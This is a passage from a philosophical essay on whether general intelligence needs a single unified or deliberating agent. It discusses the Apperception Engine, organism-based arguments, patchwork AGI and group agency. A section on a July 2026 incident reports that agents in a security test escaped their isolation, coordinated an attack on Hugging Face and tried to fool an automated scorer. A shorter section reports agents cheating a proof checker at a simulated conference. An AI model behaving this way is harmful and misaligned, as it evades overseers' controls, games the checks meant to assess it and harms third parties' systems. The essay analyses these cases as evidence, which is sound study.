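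A better argument from ownership to competence relies on the ability to revise one's values. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that a fully autonomous agent must be able to examine and change its values. They compare current AI systems to people raised under severe oppression, because others have imposed the systems' values and the systems can't critically revise them. A system that could never question its priorities might cope badly when circumstances changed. But people who have never questioned the values they were brought up with can still be excellent surgeons or engineers, so the comparison suggests that this kind of autonomy isn't necessary for wide competence.

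One argument is that good judgement requires caring whether one is right. Suppose the records show 60 boxes of insulin, but a nurse reports that the fridge is empty. A system that merely processes its records will order nothing, whereas one that cares about the truth will recognise that the records and the report can't both be correct, and ask someone to look. A system that didn't habitually check such conflicts would do badly in an open environment.

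If caring about the truth means reliably looking for one's own errors and correcting them, even when nobody has asked, then it is part of competence, but a goal-directed system could do this if accuracy were among its goals. If caring means that the truth matters to the system in some further way, those who think judgement requires caring would have to identify errors that only such a system would catch.

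Some jobs require accountability as well as skill. A hospital may insist that a pharmacist sign for dangerous drugs, partly so that someone will answer for a mistake. If Keshet is right, a machine can't fill that role however good its decisions are. But the obstacle is its standing among people rather than its skill.

Mossakowski and Grass ask whether an AGI would have to be a subject. By AGI they mean a system that performs at the level of top human experts across a wide range of non-physical tasks and can work alone for days, weeks or longer. Their criteria for a subject include agency, theory of mind (treating others as having beliefs and intentions), self-awareness, independent and normative thinking, inner continuity, and authority about one's own mental states. They think an AGI's ability to work alone for long periods suggests it could meet the criteria of agency, independent thinking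 and continuity, but that their definition is too vague to settle the matter. They also say nobody can verify from outside whether a system has authority about its own mental states. A test of performance therefore couldn't show that general intelligence requires all six criteria.

### The Apperception Engine

Richard Evans and his co-workers turned Kant's account of unity into a computer program, the Apperception Engine. It receives a short series of sensor readings and searches for a theory that explains them. The theory consists of objects, starting facts, constraints and rules for what happens next. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, require every theory to satisfy these conditions:

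- **Spatial unity:** a chain of relations connects every object to every other.
- **Conceptual unity:** every concept belongs to a constraint. For instance, "on" and "off" are alternatives, so each sensor is exactly one of them.
- **Static unity:** the facts that hold at any moment satisfy all the constraints and the rules for that moment.
- **Temporal unity:** causal rules connect each moment to the next.

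In one example, the program receives these readings from two sensors, with some missing.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor a | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| Sensor b | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

One theory adds an unseen third object and arranges all three in a ring, where each takes on its neighbour's previous state. This explains every reading and fills in the gaps, so that, for example, both sensors should be on at step 10. The program ranks smaller theories higher, measuring size as the number of starting facts plus the number of terms in the rules. This theory has six starting facts and two rules of three terms each, so its size is 12. Two other theories that fit the readings have sizes of 16 and 17.

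Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, tested the program on problems including cellular automata, which were rings of 11 cells that switched on and off according to hidden rules. The program also had to continue drum rhythms, nursery tunes, and letter sequences such as b, a, b, b, b, b, b, c, b, b, d, b. It explained that sequence with three hidden objects, one of which moved up the alphabet each time its turn came. An answer counted as correct only if the program predicted every reading withheld from it.

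| System | Cellular automata | Rhythms and tunes | Letter sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 97.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Without conceptual unity | 5.3% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Without spatial unity | 95.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Without the preference for small theories | 96.7% | 56.6% | 73.3% |
| Repeating the previous reading | 29.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Better of two neural networks | 15.5% | 1.3% | 18.7% |

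The neural networks are a weak comparison because each could learn only from the one short sequence it had to continue. The researchers acknowledge that this explains the poor scores. They call the program's results on letter sequences human-level, citing a study of 25 students who did different problems of this kind.

Removing conceptual unity ruined the program's performance, but this supports Kant less strongly than it first appears, because much of the effect comes from how the program handles time. The program treats a fact as true until an incompatible fact replaces it. Without the constraint that a sensor can't be both on and off, a sensor that has once been on stays "on" even after it has switched off. The result shows that this program needs to represent which facts exclude each other. A system that tracked change differently might not fail in this way.

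Removing spatial unity made little difference to these scores, though the condition was useful elsewhere. In another test, the program received readings from light and touch sensors that had no direct relation to each other. To connect them, it had to assume hidden cells that both kinds of sensor were detecting. People do something similar when they attribute a siren and a flashing light to one ambulance. The program got 17 of 20 such problems right.

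A unified theory can still be false. For seven of the 256 cellular automata, the program found a theory that met all the conditions but made the wrong prediction. Kant would have expected this, since on Evans's reading he was asking what it takes to represent a world at all, correctly or not.

The program has no aims and takes no actions, which the researchers left for future work. Evans also limits his account to thought that makes sense of the world, setting aside volitions and intentions. If Kant's "I think" describes only how thoughts have to fit together, the program is good evidence that a system can meet a version of Kant's condition without deliberating. It searches through candidate theories and returns the smallest one it has found when time runs out, without weighing one against another for reasons of its own.

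A Kantian could object that the program unifies a theory without representing the theory as its own, and that nothing in the program corresponds to the "I". That is true, but the objector would have to explain what an "I" would add, since the program already connects sights with sounds, fills in missing readings and predicts the next one without it.

These are also very small worlds. Each sequence contains less than 300 bits of information, and people supply the program with the basic concepts and some of the constraints, such as that "on" excludes "off". In an open environment, a system would have to discover for itself which distinctions mattered. The program is therefore a counterexample to the claim that any unified understanding needs a deliberating subject, but it can't show that a system without one could run a pharmacy.

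## The case from living organisms

Some biologists and philosophers argue that only a living organism can discover for itself which distinctions matter in an open environment, because only an organism has needs of its own. If they are right, general intelligence requires an agent that keeps itself alive, which no computer program does.

### The uses of a screwdriver

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) base their version of the argument on affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what a situation offers someone with a goal. For example, a step affords climbing, and a locked door is an obstacle to anyone who wants to get in.

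Screwdrivers are for tightening screws, but people also use them to open paint tins, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. Roli and colleagues claim that nobody could list all the uses in advance, since they depend on goals and circumstances that haven't arisen yet, but they don't claim that the number of uses is infinite. Nobody can deduce one use from another, either. An engine block makes a good paperweight because it is heavy, and it can crack coconuts because it has hard, sharp corners, but knowing about the first use doesn't reveal the second.

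The argument then runs as follows:

1. General intelligence includes improvising, which means finding new uses for things when the usual methods fail.
2. An algorithm works with the objects, properties and rules that its makers gave it, and with whatever follows from them. It can combine these in new ways but can't go beyond them.
3. An organism can go beyond them, because it has needs and notices the features of its surroundings that help or threaten it.
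4. An algorithm has no needs, so it can't improvise as an organism does, and it can't be generally intelligent in an open world.

Roli and colleagues compare an algorithm's world to a box of Lego. The bricks fit together in a huge number of ways, but someone with sticky tape and a cutter can make things that the rules for joining bricks don't cover.

Roli and colleagues also argue that giving the algorithm a body wouldn't help. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut and has only an engine block to use as a tool. Moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, or find that it can slide to the left. But it couldn't tell that the first discovery is useful and the second is not. The task may take several useful discoveries, none of which follows from the others, and the robot gets no sign of progress until the coconut breaks. They conclude that the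 robot would succeed only by luck, or because someone had already programmed in the necessary knowledge.

### How an organism picks out what matters

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) develop the third step in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. They distinguish small worlds, such as a chess program's, where every problem is well defined, from large worlds, such as the one a hospital operates in, where clues are scarce and ambiguous and the features that could matter may be endless. On the morning of a saline shortage, the hospital's pharmacy system could consider its stock levels, a strike at a port, a worried email from a nurse or the colour of the boxes. It has to pick out what is relevant, a process Jaeger and colleagues call relevance realization, before it can calculate anything.

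An engineer who wrote a second program to select the relevant features would need a third to select which features the second should consider, and so on without end. Rules of thumb have the same problem, because something has to recognise which rule suits the situation.

Jaeger and colleagues think organisms avoid this regress because they are fragile. An organism has to keep working to stay alive, so some things are good for it and others are bad. What matters to an organism also depends on what kind of organism it is. Water is as thick as syrup to a microscopic paramecium, while a porpoise hardly notices its thickness and needs a streamlined body to move through it. An algorithm, however, does nothing until something outside starts it and loses nothing when it stops.

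Even if fragility isn't the only solution, the regress is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build a generally intelligent machine.

### Agency without deliberation

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, explain what kind of agent this view has in mind. They set three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system's own activity separates it from its surroundings. A cell makes and repairs its membrane, whereas people decide which objects count as part of a "workplace".
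- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system sometimes changes how it and its environment affect each other. A diver and someone who slips off a cliff fall in much the same way, but the diver brought the fall about.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates what it does by a standard of its own, so it can fail by that standard. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity.

They apply these conditions to particular interactions. A kitten can therefore be an agent when it hunts but not when its mother warms it.

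| Interaction | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas filling a container | No | No | No | No |
| Helpful substances passively entering a cell | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A person's Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A mother warming her kitten (judged for the kitten) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

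The bacterium's standard comes from its precariousness, since it will fall apart unless it keeps rebuilding itself. The pharmacy system would fail at least two of the conditions, because its engineers decide what counts as part of it and the hospital sets its aims. Gardner and Baulin would call it "agentic", their word for systems that give an impression of autonomy. They reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, and think only organisms arguably qualify so far.

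None of the three conditions requires deliberation. Jaeger and colleagues say that even bacteria can pick out what is relevant, although they have no intentions or awareness. A bacterium may encounter food that attracts it and a toxin that repels it in the same place. It then acts on its inherited responses, without weighing reasons. Jaeger and colleagues think this differs only in complexity from a person deliberating over her options.

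On this view, general intelligence therefore requires a unified agent, but not one that deliberates. The view's three conditions also don't line up with the four grades of agency, since a bacterium meets them without making plans, while the pharmacy system plans for months without meeting them. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. But even if deliberation did develop out of self-maintenance, the argument about relevance applies to the simplest organisms as well as to people.

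### Whether a learning system's list is fixed

The second step fits a planning program that works from a written list of objects and actions. A neural network has no such list, but Roli and colleagues say its training data and scoring rule imply one.

If "list" covers so much, a fixed list may not be much of a limitation. Suppose a robot arm has seven joints with ten settings each, and its controller chooses new settings ten times a second. In one minute, the arm could carry out any of 10^4200 sequences of commands. Its makers fixed that range in advance, yet it covers everything the arm could do with a screwdriver in a minute, including uses that nobody has thought of. So uses that nobody can list may still be within an algorithm's reach. The hard part is finding a useful sequence among so many, as the robot with the coconut has to do.

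General knowledge makes the search much easier. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could work out how to open the coconut if it knew that the engine block had hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They don't count this as discovering a new use, because the answer was already implicit in what the program knew. This seems too strict. Suppose the pharmacy's fridge fails overnight and the system suggests keeping the insulin in a picnic box from the staff room, with a towel between the vials and the ice packs to stop the insulin freezing. Nobody could deduce this from the box's usual use, which is keeping sandwiches cool. A pharmacist who thought of it would get credit for improvising, even though it follows from facts about insulation, ice and insulin that a language model could learn from ordinary text.

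An open environment will also contain things that no text describes, which a system would have to learn about by trying them out. The robot in the example does badly at this partly because it starts with almost no knowledge, whereas organisms start with a great deal. According to Jaeger and colleagues, a bacterium can tell food from poison because of countless generations of trial and error among its ancestors. If inherited habits can stop the regress for a bacterium, habits acquired in training might stop it for a machine. Roli and colleagues point out that designers choose what a machine's training rewards, but the bacterium didn't choose what natural selection favored either.

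*How Organisms Come to Know the World* also says that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so none of its actions come from "the historicity of internal organization". A commenter in the forum thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that a language model's trained parameters and the text in its context are such a history. That is a good answer if the phrase just means memory, but it doesn't answer the main argument, because storing information about the past is different from keeping oneself alive.

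Roli and colleagues find support in Avida, a computer simulation of evolution. Its digital creatures can evolve into predators and parasites, but such simulations always seem to stop producing new kinds of complexity. Roli and colleagues argue that this happens because the creatures can use only what the simulation's premises allow. That is plausible, but the limit may come more from the simplicity of the simulated world than from the creatures being algorithms. A program that receives orders and messages from a real hospital, by contrast, keeps encountering things that its programmers didn't put there.

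An algorithm might be generally intelligent even if no algorithm can reproduce everything that organisms do. Roli and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's proof that there are truths about numbers that a given formal system can't prove. They add that mathematicians can still use number theory for most problems, because relevant exceptions are extremely rare in practice. Likewise, an algorithm might fail to reproduce some things organisms do and still run a pharmacy better than most people. To rule this out, Roli and colleagues would have to show that general intelligence requires something algorithms can't reproduce.

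### Artificial stakes and grounding

Engineers could try to give a machine a stake in its own survival. Suppose the hospital makes the pharmacy system pay for its own computing out of the money it saves, and deletes it if the account runs dry. Jaeger and colleagues would say that this only imitates real motivation, which has to come from a system's own precariousness. A bacterium must keep repairing itself to stay alive, and no one can lift that requirement the way the hospital could cancel its rule.

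This difference is real, but it isn't clear what a system that really could die would notice about a saline shortage that the system with the account would miss. A shortage doesn't threaten the pharmacist's life either. She notices it because she cares about her patients or her job. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that people's norms can be psychological or cultural and only indirectly linked to survival. If aims that people acquire can make a shortage relevant to them, aims acquired in training might do the same for a machine. A defender could reply that acquired aims can make things relevant only to a creature that already has bodily needs. People may come to have aims this way, but the defender would need a further argument to show that there is no other way.

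Not all defenders of the view think self-maintaining agents have to be natural organisms. Barandiaran and colleagues say their abstract definition isn't restricted to living things, and Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* uses this approach to argue that groups and combinations of people and machines can be autonomous agents. Roli and colleagues suggest building robots from living cells, but warn that people might be unable to control a machine that chose its own goals.

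In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that survival has no special role in intelligence. They count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. They argue that prediction needs only patterns in data, while the other three need grounding, which connects symbols to something outside them so that they have a consistent meaning. Grounded feedback also lets an agent tell better situations from worse ones. They think a digital environment can provide grounding, so the agent doesn't need a body. They see survival as just a difficult, long-lasting goal in a changing world, and argue that another sufficiently complex goal could require the same intelligence.

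Ma and Narayanan imagine that someone tells a language model on a server to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. The model sells code fixes, creates small software tools and puts more effort into whatever pays best. A person transfers money and gets the model onto websites that block bots, but contributes no ideas. They assume that computing and energy cost almost nothing, so the model can fail at its task without endangering itself.

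The example illustrates their position but isn't evidence for it, because they stipulate that the model works well. They also expect embodied AI to become intelligent first, since a rich enough digital environment would be hard to build. They regard the ability to create new goals as a feature of human intelligence specifically, whereas Roli and colleagues make it part of general intelligence, so the two sides partly disagree about what they are defining.

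Roli and colleagues could agree that a body isn't the missing ingredient, since they deny that having one would help a robot. The alien in the *Nature* commentary by Chen and colleagues communicates only by radio, but it is presumably alive, so it isn't a counterexample to Roli and colleagues' view either. Ma and Narayanan's point about survival is the more serious challenge. To answer it, defenders of the organism view would have to explain what staying alive teaches an agent that no other difficult goal could.

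### What would count against the view

Roli and colleagues consider the objection that nobody may be able to tell a sophisticated imitation from a true agent. They reply that their theory explains more than an algorithmic one, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason to accept the theory as a theory of life, but it doesn't identify a task that machines will fail.

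The coconut example comes closest to doing so. But if a robot did crack the coconut, Roli and colleagues could say that the solution was already implicit in its program or training. Unless they specify beforehand how much built-in knowledge is too much, they could explain away any success this way. Jaeger (2023) claims in the subtitle of *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that artificial agents "are not (and won't be) proper agents". If a proper agent has to manufacture itself, this is true of ordinary software by definition and is no longer a claim about what machines can do.

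Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, also argues that scaling up current AI won't be enough for general intelligence, and includes grounding among the missing requirements. But Bakshi makes five predictions, each with a named family of benchmarks and a result that would count against it. Roli and colleagues could turn the coconut example into a similar prediction by specifying what the robot knows at the start, choosing a tool and a task absent from its training, and predicting that it will do no better than one moving at random.

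## The case that a collective can be generally intelligent

If general intelligence is ability across a very wide range of tasks, a group might have it even when no member does. Kantians and defenders of the organism view, by contrast, both look for it in a single unified agent. A hospital can replace hips and sequence the genes of tumours, although hardly anyone who works there can do both. This example doesn't prove the more interesting claim, that parts without general intelligence could add up to a whole that has it, because hospital employees are already generally intelligent.

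### From Minsky's society to Drexler's services

In his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, describes the human mind as a society of many small processes, none of which is intelligent by itself. On this account, no single process deliberates for the whole mind, but the processes still belong to one person, who makes promises and answers for them. Someone can therefore accept Minsky's account and still think that general intelligence requires a single agent, provided that the agent may have mindless parts.

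According to *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinating many AI services, each with a limited task, than from one monolithic agent. One service might forecast saline supplies and another might check prescriptions for dangerous interactions, each stopping when its task is done. The general ability lies in the whole range of services, and none of them needs long-term aims.

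### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop this idea into what they call the patchwork AGI hypothesis. They think AGI may first appear as a network of agents that each fall short of it. The models they describe have uneven skills, so one may solve a doctoral-level problem and fail an easy one. Scaffolds add to the differences, because a scaffold that improves an agent's work in one field can make it worse in others. If agents can find each other and exchange work, one agent's strengths can make up for another's weaknesses.

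An agent in such a network can pass a task to whichever agent has the best skills or tools for it, or to a cheaper one that is good enough. If no agent can do the whole task, the network can divide it into parts or restate it. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report:

1. Agent A, the coordinator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
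3. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a report.

None of the four agents could produce the report alone, but this is because they have different tools. If agent A could also search, read filings and run code, it might not need the others. It already divides up the task and combines the findings, which is where Kant would look for unity. The example is therefore close to a single planning agent that uses the other three as tools.

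According to Anthropic, this is also the kind of cooperation AI agents are good at. They work together efficiently when one can call another like a tool, with a well-defined request and result, but struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI might emerge without a central coordinator, perhaps because agents buy skills from each other. That would be a much better counterexample to the single-agent view than the financial report.

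Whether a large network forms depends partly on communication standards. Tomašev and colleagues mention the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which give agents a common way to find and use each other's skills and outside tools. Engineers would have to build 1,225 connections to link every pair of fifty agents separately, but with a common standard they only have to connect each agent once.

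The other influence is transaction costs, the costs of arranging for someone else to do the work. Suppose a general model charges £5 to check a batch of prescriptions and a specialist charges £2. If finding the specialist, briefing it and checking its work costs £4, the hospital will use the general model. If a standard cuts that cost to 50p, the specialist is cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse while transaction costs are high, but to grow very quickly if they fall close to zero.

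People might not notice when a patchwork became an AGI, because there would be no single new system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Some members could be people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set the objectives and used people only for narrow tasks, such as carrying drugs to hospital wards.

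### Many specialists or one large model

The forum essay *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* objects to this way of thinking. It responds to a post by Seb Krier, who co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety*. The essay argues that people divide labour and trade because they can't fit all knowledge into one head or copy skills from one brain to another. AI systems can share parameters, and the leading general models are already the best at nearly everything AI can do, so the essay questions why they would stay separate enough to need a market.

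Commenters reply that even identical models need different information to do different jobs. An instance in one hospital needs that hospital's stock records and promises, and can take in only so much text at once. Instances that learn by changing their parameters may also become unable to share what they learn. The essay's author answers that a summary is usually enough and that most jobs need little special information. This is plausible for skills, since one model could know all of pharmacology, but less convincing for current facts, such as which ward has just used the last bag of saline. In any case, the objection is about whether collectives are the best way to build AGI, and they could work even if they are not.

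Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue mathematically that specialists learn more efficiently. They assume that real tasks fall into K kinds, each of which depends on only a few features of the input. If the whole input has D features and each kind of task depends on at most d of them, then with N training examples the errors are roughly:

single model: N^(−1/D)

specialists with a router: K × N^(−1/d)

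A router is a program that sends each task to the right specialist. If there are 10 kinds of task, and each depends on 4 of the input's 20 features, then 100 million examples give an error of about 0.40 for a single model and 0.10 for the specialists, leaving aside constant factors. With 10,000 examples, the single model does better, with an error of 0.63 compared with 1.0 for the specialists. The errors are equal at 100,000 examples.

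The comparison favours the specialists because Liao and colleagues assume that the router makes almost no mistakes and that the single model can't exploit the way tasks divide into kinds. A large network might learn those divisions during training and develop its own specialised parts. The result supports dividing the work, but not necessarily among separate agents. A router with specialists is also the dispatcher from the discussion of Legg and Hutter, whose formula counts the whole arrangement as one agent.

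Genewein and colleagues list large groups of AGI agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with scaling up, new methods and AI systems that improve AI. They estimate that better hardware, greater investment and more efficient algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. After ten years at that rate, developers could run about ten billion instances for every one they run today. But each agent in these groups would already be generally intelligent, so this route doesn't test whether a group can be generally intelligent when its members aren't. The agents would also need some way of working together.

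### The discursive dilemma

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown why working together is harder than it looks. Suppose a three-member purchasing group, human or artificial, has to decide whether to cancel a backup order of saline. The members agree to cancel it only if the factory has reopened and the port is open.

| Member | p: the factory has reopened | q: the port is open | p and q |
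|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority views contradict each other. The group accepts that the factory has reopened and that the port is open, yet denies that both are true. Anyone who acts on the first two votes will cancel the order, and anyone who acts on the third will keep it.

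The group could vote only on p and q and draw the conclusion from the results. It would then cancel the order, although two of its three members think cancelling is unsafe. Or it could keep the majority's answer to the third question and give up one of the others, for example by concluding that the port is closed although most members think it is open. Either way, the group must override a majority to be consistent. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls this the discursive dilemma.

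List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always give complete and consistent answers to linked questions like these if it meets three conditions: it accepts any consistent votes, treats all members equally, and settles every question by the same test, looking only at the votes on that question. A group could avoid this problem by letting one member decide everything, but it would then have a single decision-maker.

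Pettit argues that a group with a shared purpose can't tolerate inconsistency for long, because its later decisions depend on its earlier ones. He imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, it votes on whether to increase other spending too. Even if each member has a coherent budget in mind, the majority may vote yes, leaving the party with three promises it can't all keep. Its actions would then stop serving any one purpose, and neither members nor voters would take it seriously. Pettit concludes that such a group has to apply the standards of reason to its own views as well as to its members' views.

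A group can adopt a view that no member holds if it reasons from its members' votes on the separate conditions for a decision. In one of Pettit's examples, three employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They will do it if the danger is serious, the equipment works and they can afford the loss. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition gets two votes out of three, so a group that reasons from those votes will give up the pay rise.

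Pettit infers that a group of this kind is an intentional subject, with beliefs and intentions that aren't just a summary of its members' states. It can't exist without its members, and it has no perception or memory of its own. Its judgements are all-or-nothing and usually cover only matters related to its purpose. On those matters, however, it keeps its judgements consistent and acts on them, as we expect an agent to do.

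### Whether a consistent group deliberates

If Pettit is right, a collective that runs the pharmacy for a year will have to become something like a planning agent and have a standpoint, at least about saline, staff and the other things its decisions have in common. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to avoid unified agents altogether by dividing the work.

But the argument applies only where decisions are connected. A saline forecaster and a chess tutor can disagree about almost anything without harming anyone's plans. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish groups that act as one, such as companies, from systems such as markets, in which members pursue their own aims and prices coordinate them. A market can include one trader who expects a shortage and another who expects a surplus. So a collective can cover a very wide range of separate tasks without a common standpoint, and it needs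 one only within each connected project.

Consistency also doesn't make a group a deliberative subject. A chairperson who counts votes on p and q and draws the conclusion isn't weighing any reasons, and a few lines of code could do the same. But a group can't always reason forward from its old decisions, because some will turn out to be mistakes. In September, Pettit's party has to choose between its promise on taxes and its new spending plans. Always keeping the older promise would be simple but often foolish. To do better, someone has to work out which commitment the party has more reason to keep.

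The members of a human group weigh reasons by discussing what the group should do. The group then treats the result as its own decision, which is part of being a deliberative subject. It can achieve the same things whether we say that the group or its members weighed the reasons. An AI collective could likewise have a different instance settle each conflict, as the pharmacy system could with competing claims on its saline.

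Members can also manipulate the procedure. If the employee who doubts the equipment also pretends to doubt that the danger is serious, the group rejects that condition by two votes to one and she keeps her pay rise. A sceptic about group minds could say that this outcome reflects her strategy rather than the group's reasoning. Engineers who build a collective therefore need members that report their views honestly, or some way to detect when they don't.

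Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, reaches a similar position from engineering. He thinks language models already hold most of the patterns that AGI needs, and that what they lack is a layer to control how they use them. It would have four functions:

- finding the patterns relevant to a task
- checking whether the reasoning supports the answer
- recording commitments, reasons and contradictions
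- coordinating agents and deciding when to assert, revise or withhold a conclusion

The last two are close to what Pettit's party needs in September. Chang supports his proposal with tests of causal judgement and of whether models give in to user pressure. These are useful tests of reliability, but they can't show that general intelligence requires the whole layer.

### The agents in the July 2026 incident

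METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 organised themselves. It is a rare record of a large AI collective that nobody had planned. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a security test and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they shared the aim of getting the automated scorer to pass them anyway.

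The agents soon divided the work among themselves, although nobody had given them roles. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those sent while it was active. Recipients often passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to this coordinator. Other agents coordinated the Hugging Face effort and assigned members to separate "lanes". The agents also developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and "owner" to avoid interfering with each other's work, although they sometimes still came into conflict. These figures are approximate, because METR relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the records.

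METR believes the collective reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. But the collective didn't find the general method of fooling the scorer that it was looking for, and METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By Tomašev and colleagues' test, the collective showed the first sign of a patchwork AGI, abilities that its members lacked, but it didn't show the necessary breadth because all its work was in one narrow field.

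There is some evidence of a single standpoint. Of 533 agents that were already communicating before the Hugging Face effort began, more than 90% quickly joined it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for what they called the "collective". Other agents recruited them, and one recruiter told its recruit to "please honor commit". This looks like Pettit's employees giving up their pay rise, since the group's aim seems to override the member's. However, the recruits weren't always giving up much, because recruiters often chose agents with little of their budget left, and this one assured its recruit that it had no score to lose.

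The agents may also have agreed because they were so alike. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model and only about 5% from another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model with similar tasks can reach the same conclusion without any group procedure. Pettit's argument for a separate group subject depends on the group's view differing from its members' views, and here they were mostly the same.

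The agents had a common aim and something like a chain of command, but they had no common standpoint, and nothing reconciled them when they differed. The first coordinator supported the Hugging Face effort partly in the hope of finding a connection to the test's own systems, and seems to have lost interest when none turned up. Another agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the investigation. A VETO could stop two agents from using the same equipment at once, but it couldn't settle whether the project was worth pursuing.

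The incident is some evidence that a large, complicated project doesn't need a single deliberating subject, but it isn't strong evidence, because the project lasted only a few days. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when the eleven most important coordinators of the Hugging Face effort all stopped running. But so many other agents stopped at the same time that we can't tell how well the group would have managed without its coordinators.

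### The simulated conference

The agents at Genewein and colleagues' simulated mathematics conference were more openly divided. Some cheated and others protested, and they disagreed about whether they were there to get proofs past the automated checker or to find out which conjectures were true.

A group can have a single standpoint even when its members disagree, as a court can when its dissenting judges accept that the majority's ruling decides the case. The objectors at the conference didn't treat the checker's verdicts as settling anything. Their protest to the organisers and their boycott suggest that the agents had no accepted way to resolve the dispute among themselves. The objectors may have formed a smaller group with its own purpose, but the conference as a whole had at least two standpoints.

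This division may have been useful. The checker was passing worthless proofs, and if every agent had shared the cheats' view, none would have reported it. Human researchers likewise benefit from rivals who look for their mistakes. But detecting bad proofs would not be enough if the conference had to publish a list of proven conjectures that later work relied on. The agents would also need a way to decide which proofs to remove and to enforce that decision.

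## Whether a language model has one standpoint or many

Even a single agent at the simulated conference may not have had a single standpoint. Language models can already do a very wide range of tasks. If they do so without being unified subjects, that counts against the claim that general intelligence requires a unified subject. But "the agent" in a system built on a language model could refer to several things, some more unified than others.

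### One conversation and its possible agents

Suppose a surgeon spends a morning negotiating with the pharmacy system over the saline reserve. The company that runs the model sends her first message to a computer in New York and her second to one in Texas. Halfway through the morning, it switches the conversation to a newer model. At noon the hospital copies the whole conversation, so that one branch can continue with the surgeon while the other talks to the cancer ward. The agent might be any of these:

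- **The weights:** the model's trained parameters.
- **A physical instance:** a particular computer running the model.
- **A virtual instance:** the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever computers do the work.
- **The thread:** the chain of instances that take over the conversation from one another, even if they run different models.
- **The persona:** the character that the model presents, such as a helpful pharmacist. We can count a persona separately in each conversation, or treat all its appearances in one model as the same agent.

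| Candidate | New computer | New model | Two branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same agent | New agent | One agent |
| Physical instance | New agent | New agent | One per computer |
| Virtual instance | Same agent | New agent | Two agents |
| Thread | Same agent | Same agent | Two agents with a shared past |
| Persona, counted per conversation | Same agent | New agent | Two agents |
| Persona, counted per model | Same agent | New agent | One agent |

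By noon, the surgeon has talked to one agent if each thread counts as an agent, two if each virtual instance does, and at least three if each physical instance does.

David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the thread as the thing we talk to. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons. The weights are an abstract set of numbers that stays the same throughout a conversation, and they produce very different behaviour in different conversations. A single computer may process many strangers' conversations at once and only part of the surgeon's. A virtual instance ends when the company switches models, but whoever the surgeon was talking to still seems to be there.

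*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes the definition of a thread as a series of successors, where one instance is the successor of another if it receives the other's conversation history as context. Both of the noon branches receive the surgeon's history, so both are successors. Like psychological connection, the definition doesn't settle which copy has to keep an earlier promise.

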